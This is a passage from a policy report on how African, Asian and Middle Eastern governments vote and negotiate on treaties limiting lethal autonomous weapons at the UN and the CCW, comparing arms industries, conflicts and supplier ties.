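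South Africa's arms industry gives it another reason to care which autonomous weapons a treaty would ban. The industry grew large under apartheid, when other countries refused to sell South Africa weapons. The state-owned manufacturer Denel has been close to collapse in recent years, but private companies still export. Milkor builds a drone that can carry missiles, and in 2021 Paramount presented a family of loitering munitions that can fly in swarms. These companies could accept a two-tier treaty more easily than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

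South Africa's arms industry has not stopped it from giving up a weapon before. The country had made and exported landmines, but it banned them in 1997, and that September a South African diplomat, Jackie Selebi, chaired the Oslo conference that completed the Mine Ban Treaty. Governments had started the treaty process outside the CCW because the CCW had agreed only partial limits on mines. South Africa now warns against moving talks on autonomous weapons outside the CCW.

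The difference between landmines and autonomous weapons may explain the change. Many poor armies laid mines, so a treaty without the United States, Russia and China could still get many minefields cleared. Advanced autonomous weapons come from fewer producers, and a treaty without those producers would protect African countries much less. This may be why South Africa values a forum that includes them, even though they can block a treaty there.

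### Mali, Niger and the Russian connection

Mali and Niger were the only African states to vote against the first resolution on autonomous weapons in committee in November 2023. Soldiers had taken power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, and in Niger in July 2023. Both armies were fighting jihadist groups linked to al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and had bought Bayraktar TB2 armed drones from Türkiye. The two governments had also fallen out with France, the former colonial power, and moved closer to Russia, which also voted no.

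The Russian explanation fits Mali well. Fighters from the Russian company Wagner had been in the country since late 2021. In February 2023 Mali was one of only six countries that voted with Russia against a General Assembly demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Its votes on the autonomous weapons draft that November matched Russia's on all eleven paragraphs. The match is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that Moscow asked for it.

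The dates do not fit the idea that Russian military ties explain Niger's vote against the text in November 2023. Russian military instructors first arrived in Niamey in April 2024, five months after the vote. A Russian deputy defence minister visited in early December 2023, but later that month Niger moved away from Russia's position and abstained in the full Assembly. Niger had also abstained on all eleven paragraphs in November, so its vote against the whole text looks odd and may have been a mistake. Delegations do sometimes misvote or change their minds. In 2025 Yemen abstained on a resolution about landmines and told the committee afterwards that it had meant to vote yes.

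Other votes show the extent of the connection to Russia. The table covers five African governments that have friendly relations with Moscow, and its 2025 columns show committee votes.

| Country | Autonomous weapons, November 2023 | Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Landmine ban, 2025 | Ethics of nuclear weapons, 2025 | AI in nuclear command, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against | Against |
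| Mali | Against | In favour or absent | In favour | In favour | Not against |
| Niger | Against | In favour or absent | In favour | In favour | Not against |
| Burkina Faso | In favour or absent | In favour | In favour | In favour | Not against |
| Central African Republic | In favour or absent | In favour | In favour | In favour | Against |
| Burundi | In favour or absent | In favour | Abstained | In favour | Against |

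Mali and Niger both supported the landmine resolution, which only Russia voted against, and South Africa's draft on nuclear ethics, which Russia also opposed. The Central African Republic voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, although Russian fighters have protected its president since 2018. That makes it the strongest counterexample to the view that Russian military help secures votes on these weapons. Russia opposed the 2024 resolution and called its purpose unacceptable in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

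Drone purchases explain even less about how African states vote. Nigeria, Ethiopia, Morocco, Togo and Burkina Faso have all bought armed drones, and none of them voted against the resolution or abstained in 2023 or 2024. Pilots on the ground fly these drones, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not restrict their use as long as a person chooses each target.

In 2025, African states cast their no votes on different resolutions. Burundi opposed both the general resolution on military AI and the one on AI in nuclear command, according to the United Nations, and the Central African Republic opposed the one on nuclear command. The United States, Britain and France also voted against the nuclear command resolution, so these votes cannot be read simply as support for Russia. Burundi's vote on nuclear command is the more surprising of the two, because its ratification in 2009 brought Africa's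 nuclear-weapon-free zone into force.

Reaching Critical Will's totals do not identify the states that withheld support from the autonomous weapons resolution itself in December 2025, and the count for October 2026 also does not show whether any African states were opposed. A missing yes vote is weak evidence of opposition in any case. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that Botswana, the Central African Republic, the Republic of the Congo and Eswatini did not vote yes in committee in 2024 but did so in the full Assembly. The UN General Assembly record shows that Benin did not vote in the full Assembly that year, although it belongs to ECOWAS.

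### Drones in Sudan, Libya and the Sahel

Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces have been at war since April 2023, and both use drones far from the front. The army has flown Iranian and Turkish models. The Rapid Support Forces have used Chinese-made ones, which UN experts and researchers have linked to the United Arab Emirates, though the Emirates deny supplying them.

*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites UN reports that drones killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, in Darfur and North Kordofan over one weekend in November 2026. Another strike hit a health centre in Blue Nile state and killed a Red Crescent volunteer who was giving first aid. A Sudanese official said a single attack that autumn killed more than 150 people.

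In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, governments have used drones mainly against insurgents, but the strikes have also killed civilians. Human Rights Watch reported that Malian strikes killed at least 13, including seven children, in the northern village of Amasrakad in March 2024. Insurgents now use drones too. JNIM, al-Qaeda's branch in the region, has dropped explosives from cheap commercial drones since 2023. After Algeria shot down a Malian drone near the two countries' border in the spring of 2025, Mali and its allies Burkina Faso and Niger recalled their ambassadors from Algeria.

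Supporters of a treaty cite these wars as a warning. Deen opened his article with drones in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars, and treated them as autonomous weapons. Most are not autonomous, because an operator watches a screen and decides when to fire. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore have prevented few, if any, of the known killings in Sudan.

The better argument for a treaty concerns future weapons. Armies block remotely piloted drones by jamming their radio links, and the usual response is to let the drone finish its attack without an operator. This may already have happened in Africa. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces loyal to Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the drones could attack without a link to an operator. It did not establish that they had done so or that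 anyone had died, and the manufacturer said a person always makes the decision to attack. But the report showed how quickly such weapons could reach an African war despite a UN arms embargo.

Sceptics can cite the same wars to argue that new rules would make little difference. Bombing a clinic is already a war crime, but that has not stopped either side in Sudan. The UN has banned arms deliveries to Darfur since 2004, and weapons still arrive. On this view, outside powers should stop supplying the fighters before anyone writes another treaty. The argument is strong against a protocol that covers only how armies use autonomous weapons, but weaker against one that also restricts sales, the main worry of the representatives in Freetown.

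African governments at war have a different objection, which is clearer from their weapons purchases than from their statements in Geneva. Drones let small armies watch huge areas and strike without risking pilots. In late 2021, drones helped Ethiopia's government stop Tigrayan rebels who were advancing towards Addis Ababa. A few weeks later, an Ethiopian strike killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced families. A government that believes drones saved it will be careful about any text that could limit them, even if it votes yes at the UN in New York.

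### Why so few African delegations speak

About half of Africa's states are outside the CCW and have no say in its decisions. Those that are parties also have practical trouble taking part. Many African missions in Geneva have only a few diplomats, who also cover human rights, health, trade and refugees, while the expert group meets for ten days a year and argues over single words. Officials who know the subject usually work in the capital, and flights and hotels in Geneva are expensive. A CCW sponsorship programme pays for some delegates from poorer countries, but it depends on voluntary contributions.

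Moving the talks to the General Assembly would help a few governments held back by membership or travel costs, but the New York consultations of May 2025 suggest that these are only part of the problem. Every African state has a mission in New York and had the right to speak there, yet only seven did: Algeria, Egypt, Malawi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, South Africa and Zimbabwe. Algeria spoke in four of the thematic sessions. Nigeria spoke in two, and had also spoken earlier, when the chair of the Geneva talks reported. Egypt, Nigeria and Zimbabwe are not parties to the CCW, so for them the meeting was a rare chance to speak on equal terms.

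Small missions can't cover every subject, and most African ones concentrate on those that affect them now. Sane devoted nearly all of his October 2025 speech on conventional weapons to small arms, which kill far more Africans than autonomous weapons do. African governments also had enough diplomats to lead the campaign for a UN tax convention, so their silence on autonomous weapons partly reflects their priorities. A government that changes its priorities can state its position even with a small staff. Liberia, which has one of the continent's smaller diplomatic services, explained its votes on at least six conventional weapons drafts in 2025, including the one on autonomous weapons.

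## Where do Indonesia and other Asian and Middle Eastern states stand?

In UN disarmament debates, Indonesia speaks for itself and also coordinates positions for the Non-Aligned Movement, whose draft resolutions it submits to the First Committee. It coordinated positions for 118 states at the NPT review conference in spring 2026, according to RRI's state radio report *Indonesia Reaffirms Commitment to Nuclear Disarmament at the 2026 NPT* (2026). At the UN debate in October 2025, the Movement's common statement demanded a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Indonesia's own speech did not.

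### What Indonesia wants

In that speech, Indonesia named AI and autonomous systems among the technologies "reshaping warfare and international security". It wanted human control to remain central and developing countries to have "a voice in norm-setting". It also warned against letting "unilateral advantage" guide innovation.

Indonesia was generally willing to ask for binding rules. In the same speech it urged every state to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, said that states must ban explosive weapons in populated areas, and supported work towards a binding instrument against weapons in outer space. It did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, but this probably reflects low priority more than opposition, since it also aligned itself with the Movement's statement.

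In February 2025 the Turkish manufacturer Baykar and the Indonesian company Republikorp agreed to build drones together in Indonesia, with plans for 60 TB3s and nine of the larger Akinci. People fly these aircraft by remote control, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not stop the project. But a government learning to build drones from a foreign partner will look closely at any clause that restricts the transfer of equipment or know-how.

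### The Non-Aligned Movement's common statement

Uganda, which chairs the Non-Aligned Movement, delivered the Movement's common statement to the First Committee on 8 October 2025. Only one of its 73 paragraphs deals with autonomous weapons. The Movement as a whole said there that these weapons raise ethical, legal and security questions that states should thoroughly discuss. Only the members that are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) called for a treaty, saying that they "have agreed that there is an urgent need to pursue a legally-binding instrument".

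That wording oddly leaves out Indonesia, which is not a party to the CCW, but includes India, which is a party and opposes a binding protocol.

Like India, other members have cast votes that do not match the statement. Two months later the General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the 13 states that withheld support. Of the six that belong to the Movement, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea voted against, and Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Belarus, Burundi, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia are also CCW parties, so the statement declaring an urgent need for a treaty was nominally theirs too.

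The Movement can issue such a statement because its common positions are not binding and it reuses much of their wording each year. The demand for a treaty goes back at least to 2018, when Venezuela submitted a working paper to the expert group on the Movement's behalf. A member that dislikes the sentence can let it stand and explain its own view separately, as India does, instead of arguing over it with many friendly governments.

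The Movement has not put much effort into the demand either. It announced seven draft resolutions of its own for the 2025 session, on subjects such as disarmament and development, environmental standards and the Indian Ocean. None dealt with autonomous weapons or AI.

Speaking for all its members on military AI, the Movement asked for a "holistic, transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory framework" within the UN but did not mention a treaty. It also said that no measure should undermine equitable access to AI for peaceful purposes, and that richer countries should share equipment and knowledge. Iran, India and Brazil's allies in Geneva could all accept this position because it did not specify what the framework would forbid.

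Elsewhere in the statement the Movement defended the right of states to make, buy, import and export conventional arms, with no "undue restriction" on transfers. West African governments would like a treaty to limit sales of autonomous weapons. Such limits could conflict with that principle, depending on which restrictions count as undue.

The Non-Aligned Movement's Geneva chapter told CCW parties that the highest priority must be to limit "the most sophisticated and destructive conventional weapons". Autonomous weapons fit that description well, since rich countries have led their development. The principle is harder to apply now that several members of the Movement make armed drones.

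### What Indonesia loses by staying outside the CCW

In New York in May 2025, the expert group's chair told states outside the CCW that they were welcome to attend as observers, "or even better, accede", according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. To join, a state only has to accept the convention and at least two of its protocols, and its membership takes effect six months later.

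Indonesia is an observer to the CCW, so it has no part in the consensus. If the parties adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons, Indonesia will have to join the convention before it can join the protocol. The 2025 resolution also addressed its main request to CCW parties, so an Indonesian yes vote in New York amounted to asking other governments to act.

CNA reported that the November 2026 conference set 2028 as the target for finishing the talks. If Indonesia joined in 2027, it would have a full say before they ended. Joining would also strengthen its position within the Movement, because it would then be one of the members asking for a treaty and could speak for them.

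Membership does not fully explain why Indonesia has said so little. It had equal standing at the May 2025 consultations in New York, but Reaching Critical Will lists it as speaking only once, after the chair of the Geneva talks reported. It did not speak in the sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology or ethics.

### The Philippines and its quieter neighbours

The Philippines is the strongest supporter of a treaty in Southeast Asia. It belongs to the CCW, where it was one of the 13 countries that proposed a sixth protocol in 2022. In 2023 it was among the first ten states to join Austria in sponsoring the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems Gives States Historic Opportunity to #VoteAgainstTheMachine* (2023). That December it hosted a conference in Manila for Asian and Pacific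 governments. It was still a sponsor in 2025, and the only one from Southeast Asia.

The Philippines takes this position despite threats to its security. Chinese coast guard ships have rammed its vessels and fired water cannon at them in the South China Sea, and the country depends on a defence treaty with the United States. It sponsored the 2025 resolution even though the United States voted against it.

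The Philippines' position fits its record on other weapons better. It has joined the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and the prohibition of nuclear weapons, and in 2025 it submitted the annual draft on cluster munitions for that treaty's coordinating committee. It buys most of its advanced weapons abroad, so it has a smaller arms industry to protect than India or Türkiye.

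Most other Southeast Asian governments leave the subject to group statements. In the October 2025 debate on conventional weapons, Malaysia associated itself with the statements of the Movement and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to a United Nations transcript. The Philippines and Indonesia were the only ASEAN members to speak at the New York consultations. Most of ASEAN's 11 members, including Malaysia and Thailand, are not parties to the CCW. Singapore speaks often in Geneva, but it has endorsed the voluntary declaration that the United States launched and has not sponsored the resolutions.

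### ASEAN's texts on military AI

ASEAN has a common position on military AI. Its defence ministers adopted a joint statement in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025, in which they promised to ensure that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines" (ASEAN, 2025). They also recognised the need for safeguards, including human judgement and control over the use of force.

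The ministers named an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence on AI and a lower threshold for conflict as risks. They also cited greater precision and accuracy as benefits, and acknowledged that their armed forces were already using AI. Two of their four commitments are about building the region's skills and technology through joint research, training, and transfers "on mutually agreed terms". Under those terms, the owner of a technology can refuse to share it or set a price. The Movement attached no such condition when it asked for technology transfer.

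The ministers did not mention autonomous weapons or the CCW. They cited the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI, but not its resolution on autonomous weapons from the same month. The omission allowed the Philippines to sign alongside neighbours that have shown little interest in a treaty.

Capacity-building also addresses differences in capacity within the region. A chair's report published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, identified disparities in AI among ASEAN members as a key challenge. Singapore has a strong technology sector, while Laos and Cambodia have small defence budgets and few specialists. In October 2025 Malaysia's defence minister, Khaled Nordin, said ASEAN defence ministers would adopt a statement on AI in defence at that autumn's meetings, as reported in The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025).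 He presented it as a commitment to use AI responsibly.

ASEAN's members have agreed to binding arms rules before, in the 1995 Bangkok Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from Southeast Asia. They had no nuclear weapons to give up, but any of them could one day want autonomous weapons. The Philippines had a chance to raise the subject as ASEAN chair in 2026, but a common position would have needed every member's agreement.

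### Türkiye, Iran and the Gulf states

Several Middle Eastern governments make or buy armed drones in large numbers, but they have not all voted the same way. The table compares them with Egypt and China. "In favour or absent" means that the UN's published summary does not list the state as opposing the text or abstaining.

| Country | CCW | Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Military AI, December 2025 |
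|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Party | Abstained | In favour or absent |
| Iran | Outside | Abstained | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Party | Abstained | Abstained |
| United Arab Emirates | Party | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| Egypt | Signatory only | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| China | Party | Abstained | In favour or absent |

Türkiye has the largest export business of the four Middle Eastern drone powers. Its defence and aerospace exports were about $7.1 billion in 2024, and Baykar earned about $1.8 billion of that. More than 30 countries have bought Baykar's TB2. UN experts wrote about the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the state-linked company STM.

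Of these products, a treaty would mainly affect the Kargu, because it can find targets by itself. Türkiye has said little in public about why it abstains. When it accepted the expert group's text in September 2026, it insisted that the text created no duties beyond existing law. That suggests it objects to new obligations in general rather than to a particular paragraph.

The use of Turkish drones has also led to support for limits. Azerbaijan used them, along with Israeli loitering munitions, to defeat Armenia in the 2020 war, and Armenia co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Azerbaijan did not vote on the 2024 resolution, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

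Iran gives more reasons than any other abstainer in the region. When it abstained on the military AI resolution in November 2025, its delegate said it would be premature to claim that international law, including humanitarian law, fully applied to AI, a position few governments take. He wanted a comprehensive study first (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). Russia and India also resist new rules, but both hold that existing humanitarian law is enough.

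Iran also objected to the phrase "responsible application", which it considered ambiguous and restrictive, and voted against the paragraphs that used it. It claimed an "inalienable right" for all states to develop and use emerging technologies, and said that a few countries must not monopolise them. Iran has been under sanctions and arms embargoes for decades, so it has reason to suspect that a standard of responsible use would become another justification for denying it technology.

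Iran's drone force is large and cheap. Iranian media reported in January 2025 that the army had received 1,000 new drones, and Israel said Iran launched more than 1,000 at it during their 12-day war that June. The best known, the Shahed-136, flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover the basic model, because the drone does not choose its target, but might cover newer versions. Ukrainian officials have reported finding cameras and AI processors in some Russian-built versions, which could let the drone recognise targets on its own.

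Pakistan's early call for a ban was partly a response to American drone strikes on its territory. Iran has not called for limits, even though it has suffered far heavier attacks from Israel, which has some of the world's most advanced autonomous systems. The reason may be that Iran's air force is old and weak, so it relies on its own drones to strike back.

Saudi Arabia imports most of its weapons. It spent about $80 billion on its armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In 2023 it ordered Akinci drones from Baykar under an agreement that included local production. Baykar called the contract the largest defence export in Turkish history. The Saudi government wants half of its military spending to go to Saudi suppliers by 2030.

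Saudi Arabia abstained in votes on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025 and in the December 2025 vote on military AI. It does not appear among the states that explained their votes on the military AI text in committee. In September 2019, a drone and missile attack briefly cut its oil output by about half. The attack could have been a reason to support limits, but Yemen's Houthi movement claimed responsibility, and a treaty between governments would not directly restrain an armed group.

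The United Arab Emirates builds much more of its own military equipment than Saudi Arabia does. In 2019 it merged about 25 companies into EDGE, a state-owned group that makes loitering munitions and drones designed to fly in swarms. EDGE has annual revenue of about $5 billion. The Emirates abstained in the 2023 vote on autonomous weapons but not in 2024 or 2025. If the size of the local industry decided these votes, the Emirates would be more likely than Saudi Arabia to abstain.

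A change of government can also change a vote. Syria abstained on the resolution on 2 December 2024. Bashar al-Assad's government, an ally of Russia and Iran, fell six days later, and a year later Syria did not abstain or vote against the resolution.

### Egypt's demand for strict rules

Egypt asked for a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2014, at the first meeting on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Cuba, Ecuador and the Holy See did the same that week, and Pakistan had done so a year earlier. Egypt's objection is ethical, so it does not depend on how accurate the weapons become.

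Egypt is also a major military power. SIPRI ranked it eighth among the world's arms importers for 2020 to 2024, and its air force has used Chinese armed drones against militants in Sinai. But its closest rival in military technology is Israel, with which it has been at peace since 1979. A treaty that held back the most advanced systems would restrict Egypt less than Israel, much as Pakistan expects a treaty to restrict India more than itself.

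Egypt is asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its record on other treaties makes it uncertain whether it would join. It signed the CCW in 1981 but never ratified it. It has not signed the Chemical Weapons Convention or ratified the biological weapons treaty, and it links both refusals to Israel's absence from the NPT. Egypt would probably demand that Israel accept a treaty on autonomous weapons before Egypt joined, and Israel voted against the 2025 resolution.

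That link explains why Egypt works so hard for a zone free of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. The Assembly's 2025 resolution on the zone passed by 173 votes to 3. For decades, Egypt has campaigned for rules on equal terms while declining to accept them alone.

### China's narrow ban

China calls itself the largest developing country, although SIPRI put its military spending at about $314 billion in 2024, second only to the United States. It also supplies combat drones to the region, where its customers have included Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt. By SIPRI's count, it delivered about 280 of them to 17 countries in the decade to 2022.

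In April 2018 China told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In working papers, China has defined such weapons by five features. In its 2022 paper it called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and said states should prohibit them. The table gives each feature with an example of a weapon that lacks it.

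| Feature of an "unacceptable" weapon | Example of a weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|
| It carries enough explosive or other means to kill | A drone that only jams radios |
| No person intervenes or has control at any stage of the task | A drone whose operator approves the search area during the flight |
| Nobody can stop it after it starts | A drone with an abort command |
| It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets | A munition programmed to attack only radars |
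| It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect | A drone whose software stays fixed after launch |

If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing an army would want to build, since commanders have no use for a weapon that attacks their own troops and cannot be stopped. Existing law already forbids weapons that kill indiscriminately. The Chinese proposal would allow a loitering munition that hunts for radars, and a drone that finds and attacks armed men by itself, provided that someone could call it back. The Red Cross wants to ban that kind of drone altogether.

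China's 2022 paper can be read somewhat more strictly. In it, China described the five features as an incomplete list and also set conditions for "acceptable" weapons. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with humanitarian law. A rule requiring a working abort command would affect one important type, drones that finish their attack after jamming has cut their radio link. But China has not explained whether a weapon would be unlawful if its abort command stopped working in battle.

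Definitions have taken up much of the expert group's time. In August 2024, delegations spent many hours on the "characterization" of autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The description in the September 2026 text is far broader than China's because it covers weapons whether or not anyone can switch them off.

China could join the consensus on that text because the wide description settles only which weapons the talks are about, not which of them to ban. Chinese diplomats can still argue that the prohibited tier should contain only weapons with the five features. In the General Assembly, where it has no veto, China abstained on the subject every year from 2023 to 2025.

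## Do security threats and weapons industries explain the split?

Countries that make armed drones don't all resist limits on autonomous weapons. China exports combat drones and wants only a very narrow ban on autonomous weapons. India, Türkiye and Iran also make armed drones, and all three have voted against the General Assembly's resolutions or abstained. But Pakistan, which makes them too, has asked for a treaty since 2013.

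Four explanations for resistance to binding limits recur in the debate. Countries that produce weapons may want to protect their industry. Countries with an armed rival or an insurgency may not want to give up a useful weapon. Countries that depend on a great power may follow its lead. Others may distrust arms control because earlier treaties froze inequalities between states, as the NPT did. If any of these explanations is right, the countries it describes should resist more often than other countries.

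### Twelve countries compared

The table covers twelve developing countries, counting Türkiye as developing. "Resisted" means that a country voted against the autonomous weapons resolution or abstained in the full Assembly that December.

| Country | Builds armed drones | Fighting, 2021–25 | Main arms supplier, 2021–25 | Weapons treaties joined | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Pakistan, insurgents | Russia, 40% | None | 2023, 2024 |
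| Pakistan | Yes | India, insurgents | China, 80% | None | Never |
| Türkiye | Yes | Kurdish insurgents | Germany, 31% | Mines | 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| Iran | Yes | Israel | Russia, 100% | None | 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Project | Houthis | United States, 77% | None | 2023, 2024, 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Houthis | United States, 42% | None | 2023 |
| Egypt | Project | Insurgents in Sinai | France, 39% | None | Never |
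| Brazil | Project | None | France, 62% | Mines, arms trade | Never |
| South Africa | Yes | None at home | Not ranked | All three | Never |
| Indonesia | Project | Separatists in Papua | Italy, 40% | Mines | Never |
| Philippines | No | Communist and Islamist insurgents | South Korea, 42% | All three | Never |
| Mali | No | Jihadists, separatists | Russia, not ranked | All three | 2023 |

The supplier figures come from *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), a SIPRI fact sheet that counts deliveries of major weapons. It does not rank suppliers for Mali or South Africa. Mali appears under Russia because Russia has sent it combat aircraft and helicopters since 2021. South Africa imports few major weapons.

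The drone production column is the least reliable because SIPRI's fact sheet does not cover drone production, so its entries come from company and government announcements. "Yes" means that a national manufacturer had built armed drones or loitering munitions by the end of 2025, and "project" means only plans or prototypes. The fighting column includes wars with other states and with armed groups at home or across a border. The treaties are those on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade, and a signature without ratification does not count.

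Six of the twelve countries resisted at least once. The next table shows how many of them had each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Resisted, among countries with it | Resisted, among countries without it | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds armed drones | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 28% |
| Fighting, 2021–25 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 23% |
| Main supplier is the United States, Russia or China | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4% |
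| Joined none of the three treaties | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 28% |

There are 924 ways to choose six resisting countries out of twelve, and in 262 of them, or 28 per cent, at least four of the six are drone makers. A split that uneven would therefore occur often even if making drones had no effect on votes.

Pakistan and India both have all four characteristics, but India has resisted twice and Pakistan never has, so the table leaves out whatever explains the difference.

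### Weapons industries

Large arms exporters resist binding limits more often than other countries. In December 2025, at least four of the ten largest exporters (the United States, Russia, China and Israel) voted against the resolution or abstained, compared with at most nine of the other 183 UN members. CNA attributed the weak outcome of the November 2026 conference to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

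The pattern is less clear among developing countries. George and colleagues' list of the 25 largest arms exporters includes four countries from the G77: China, South Africa, Brazil and Iran. China and Iran abstained every year, while South Africa and Brazil voted yes and asked for negotiations. Brazil and Iran each account for 0.3 per cent of world exports, but Brazil sells mainly to Portugal and Hungary, and Iran mainly to Russia.

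Brazil's case suggests that the kind of weapon matters more than the size of the industry. A treaty would affect little of Embraer's business but could cover the Turkish Kargu drone or newer versions of Iran's Shahed. SIPRI's data cannot test this idea well because they weight deliveries by military value, so small, cheap drones add little to the totals compared with fighters and frigates.

The industrial explanation fits Türkiye best, but even there the timing is a problem. Stop Killer Robots (2020) listed Türkiye, but not India, among eight states firmly opposed to negotiating a treaty. The list dates from March 2020, six months before Azerbaijan's war with Armenia made Turkish drones famous. Türkiye's share of world arms exports then doubled, from 0.9 per cent in 2016–20 to 1.8 per cent in 2021–25. That growth cannot have caused Türkiye's opposition, although the hope of it might have.

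Türkiye's weapons industry is the most likely explanation for its position, since its other characteristics explain it less well. No other NATO member voted against the 2023 resolution or abstained. The PKK, the Kurdish group that had fought the Turkish state since 1984, announced in May 2025 that it would disband, but Türkiye abstained again that December. Türkiye has also joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so it doesn't reject limits on weapons in general.

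Arms producers and their customers can also disagree about a treaty. Pakistan, which wants one, was the largest buyer of Turkish arms in 2021–25, with 16 per cent of the total.

### Armed rivals and insurgents

Ten of the twelve countries were involved in fighting between 2021 and 2025, so fighting alone cannot distinguish the supporters of binding limits from the rest. Brazil and South Africa, the two that did not fight, have never resisted limits, but neither have Pakistan, Egypt, Indonesia or the Philippines, which did fight.

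Pairs of rivals offer a better test, because the two countries face each other with many of the same weapons. India and Pakistan took opposite sides. Morocco and Algeria are by far Africa's largest arms importers, and George and colleagues say tension between the two is a major reason. Yet Human Rights Watch counts both among the 30 countries that had called for a ban since 2013. Cambodia and Thailand fought each other with imported weapons in 2025, and neither resisted that December. Gulf rivals Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained every year. Having a rival does not reliably push a country in either direction.

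A country's position on limits may depend on whether it expects to gain less from the weapons than its rival. Pradhan links India's wish to keep its technological options open to both Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and China's military modernisation. Pakistan, the smaller power, asks for limits. But the size of India's lead over Pakistan depends on the measure. India spends nearly nine times as much on its armed forces, but in 2021–25 it imported only about twice as many major weapons, because China has supplied Pakistan so heavily. India also makes more weapons of its own, which import figures leave out.

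Europe provides a test of the idea that fear of a stronger neighbour decides votes. The three Baltic states, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in December 2024. A year later, at least four of the six no longer abstained. The resolution had become milder by then, but Russia's war in Ukraine continued and the threat had not eased. During the same year, the Baltic states and Poland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Fear of Russia led them to give up a treaty that bound their armies, but it did not keep them from supporting a non-binding resolution.

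Governments at war may instead express doubts by abstaining on individual paragraphs. In the First Committee's 2025 vote on military AI, Ethiopia abstained on at least three operative paragraphs and Sudan on at least one, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Both then voted for the text as a whole. Their abstentions fit the threat explanation, but Cuba and Algeria also abstained, and they were not fighting wars.

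### Great powers and the weapons they supply

The most uneven split in the second table was by dependence on a great power. Five of the six countries that buy mainly from the United States, Russia or China resisted at least once. Among the other six, only Türkiye did.

The result does not hold in a larger sample. Not counting China, SIPRI's list of the 40 largest arms importers includes seven more G77 members: Algeria, Bahrain, Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar, Singapore and Thailand. All but Singapore buy mainly from one of the three great powers, and none of the seven ever resisted. Including them raises the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance from 4 per cent to 24 per cent.

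Countries' positions also don't reliably match those of their main arms suppliers, or change with them. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy mostly American weapons, abstained. By 2025 the United States was voting against, and the Emirates had stopped abstaining. Bahrain gets 99 per cent of its imported arms from the United States and has never resisted binding limits. Pakistan asks for a treaty even though it buys mostly from China, which abstains every year.

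Russia's arms customers look more likely to follow their supplier. George and colleagues identify Russia as the largest supplier of Algeria, Belarus, China, India, Iran and Kazakhstan, and four of those six resisted in December 2024. Of the six comparable American customers, only Saudi Arabia did. But Western sanctions leave Belarus and Iran with few other suppliers and give them reasons to suspect rules that Western governments support. Their conflict with Western governments may therefore explain both their purchases and their votes. Russia's share of India's arms purchases fell slowly, from 70 per cent in 2011–15 to 40 per cent in 2021–25, while India's vote moved from no to yes in two years.

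Alignment with Russia explains Mali's position better than any other country's, though only for a time. In 2023 Mali voted with Russia against the autonomous weapons resolution. In the same session it voted with Russia, China and six others against a resolution on reducing threats in space, according to the United Nations. Mali has no military interest in space that could explain this vote.

By November 2025 Mali had changed its position and voted for the military AI resolution, which Russia opposed. Its war with jihadist groups was at least as dangerous as in 2023, so the insurgency cannot explain the change. Mali had also joined all three weapons treaties and makes no drones. Of the four explanations, only alignment with Russia fits its 2023 vote, and none explains why it later voted differently from Russia.

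### Distrust of earlier arms control

A government with a strong grievance about one arms control treaty can still want another. In the early 1970s, Brazil's ambassador in Washington, João Augusto de Araújo Castro, argued that the NPT was part of an attempt to freeze the distribution of world power. Brazil stayed out of the treaty until 1998, but it now leads the joint statements asking for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

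India and Pakistan share a grievance about the NPT but disagree about autonomous weapons. In 2025 they alone voted against one preamble paragraph in Japan's draft on nuclear disarmament. They also voted with Argentina, Israel and North Korea against two paragraphs of an Egyptian draft on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East.

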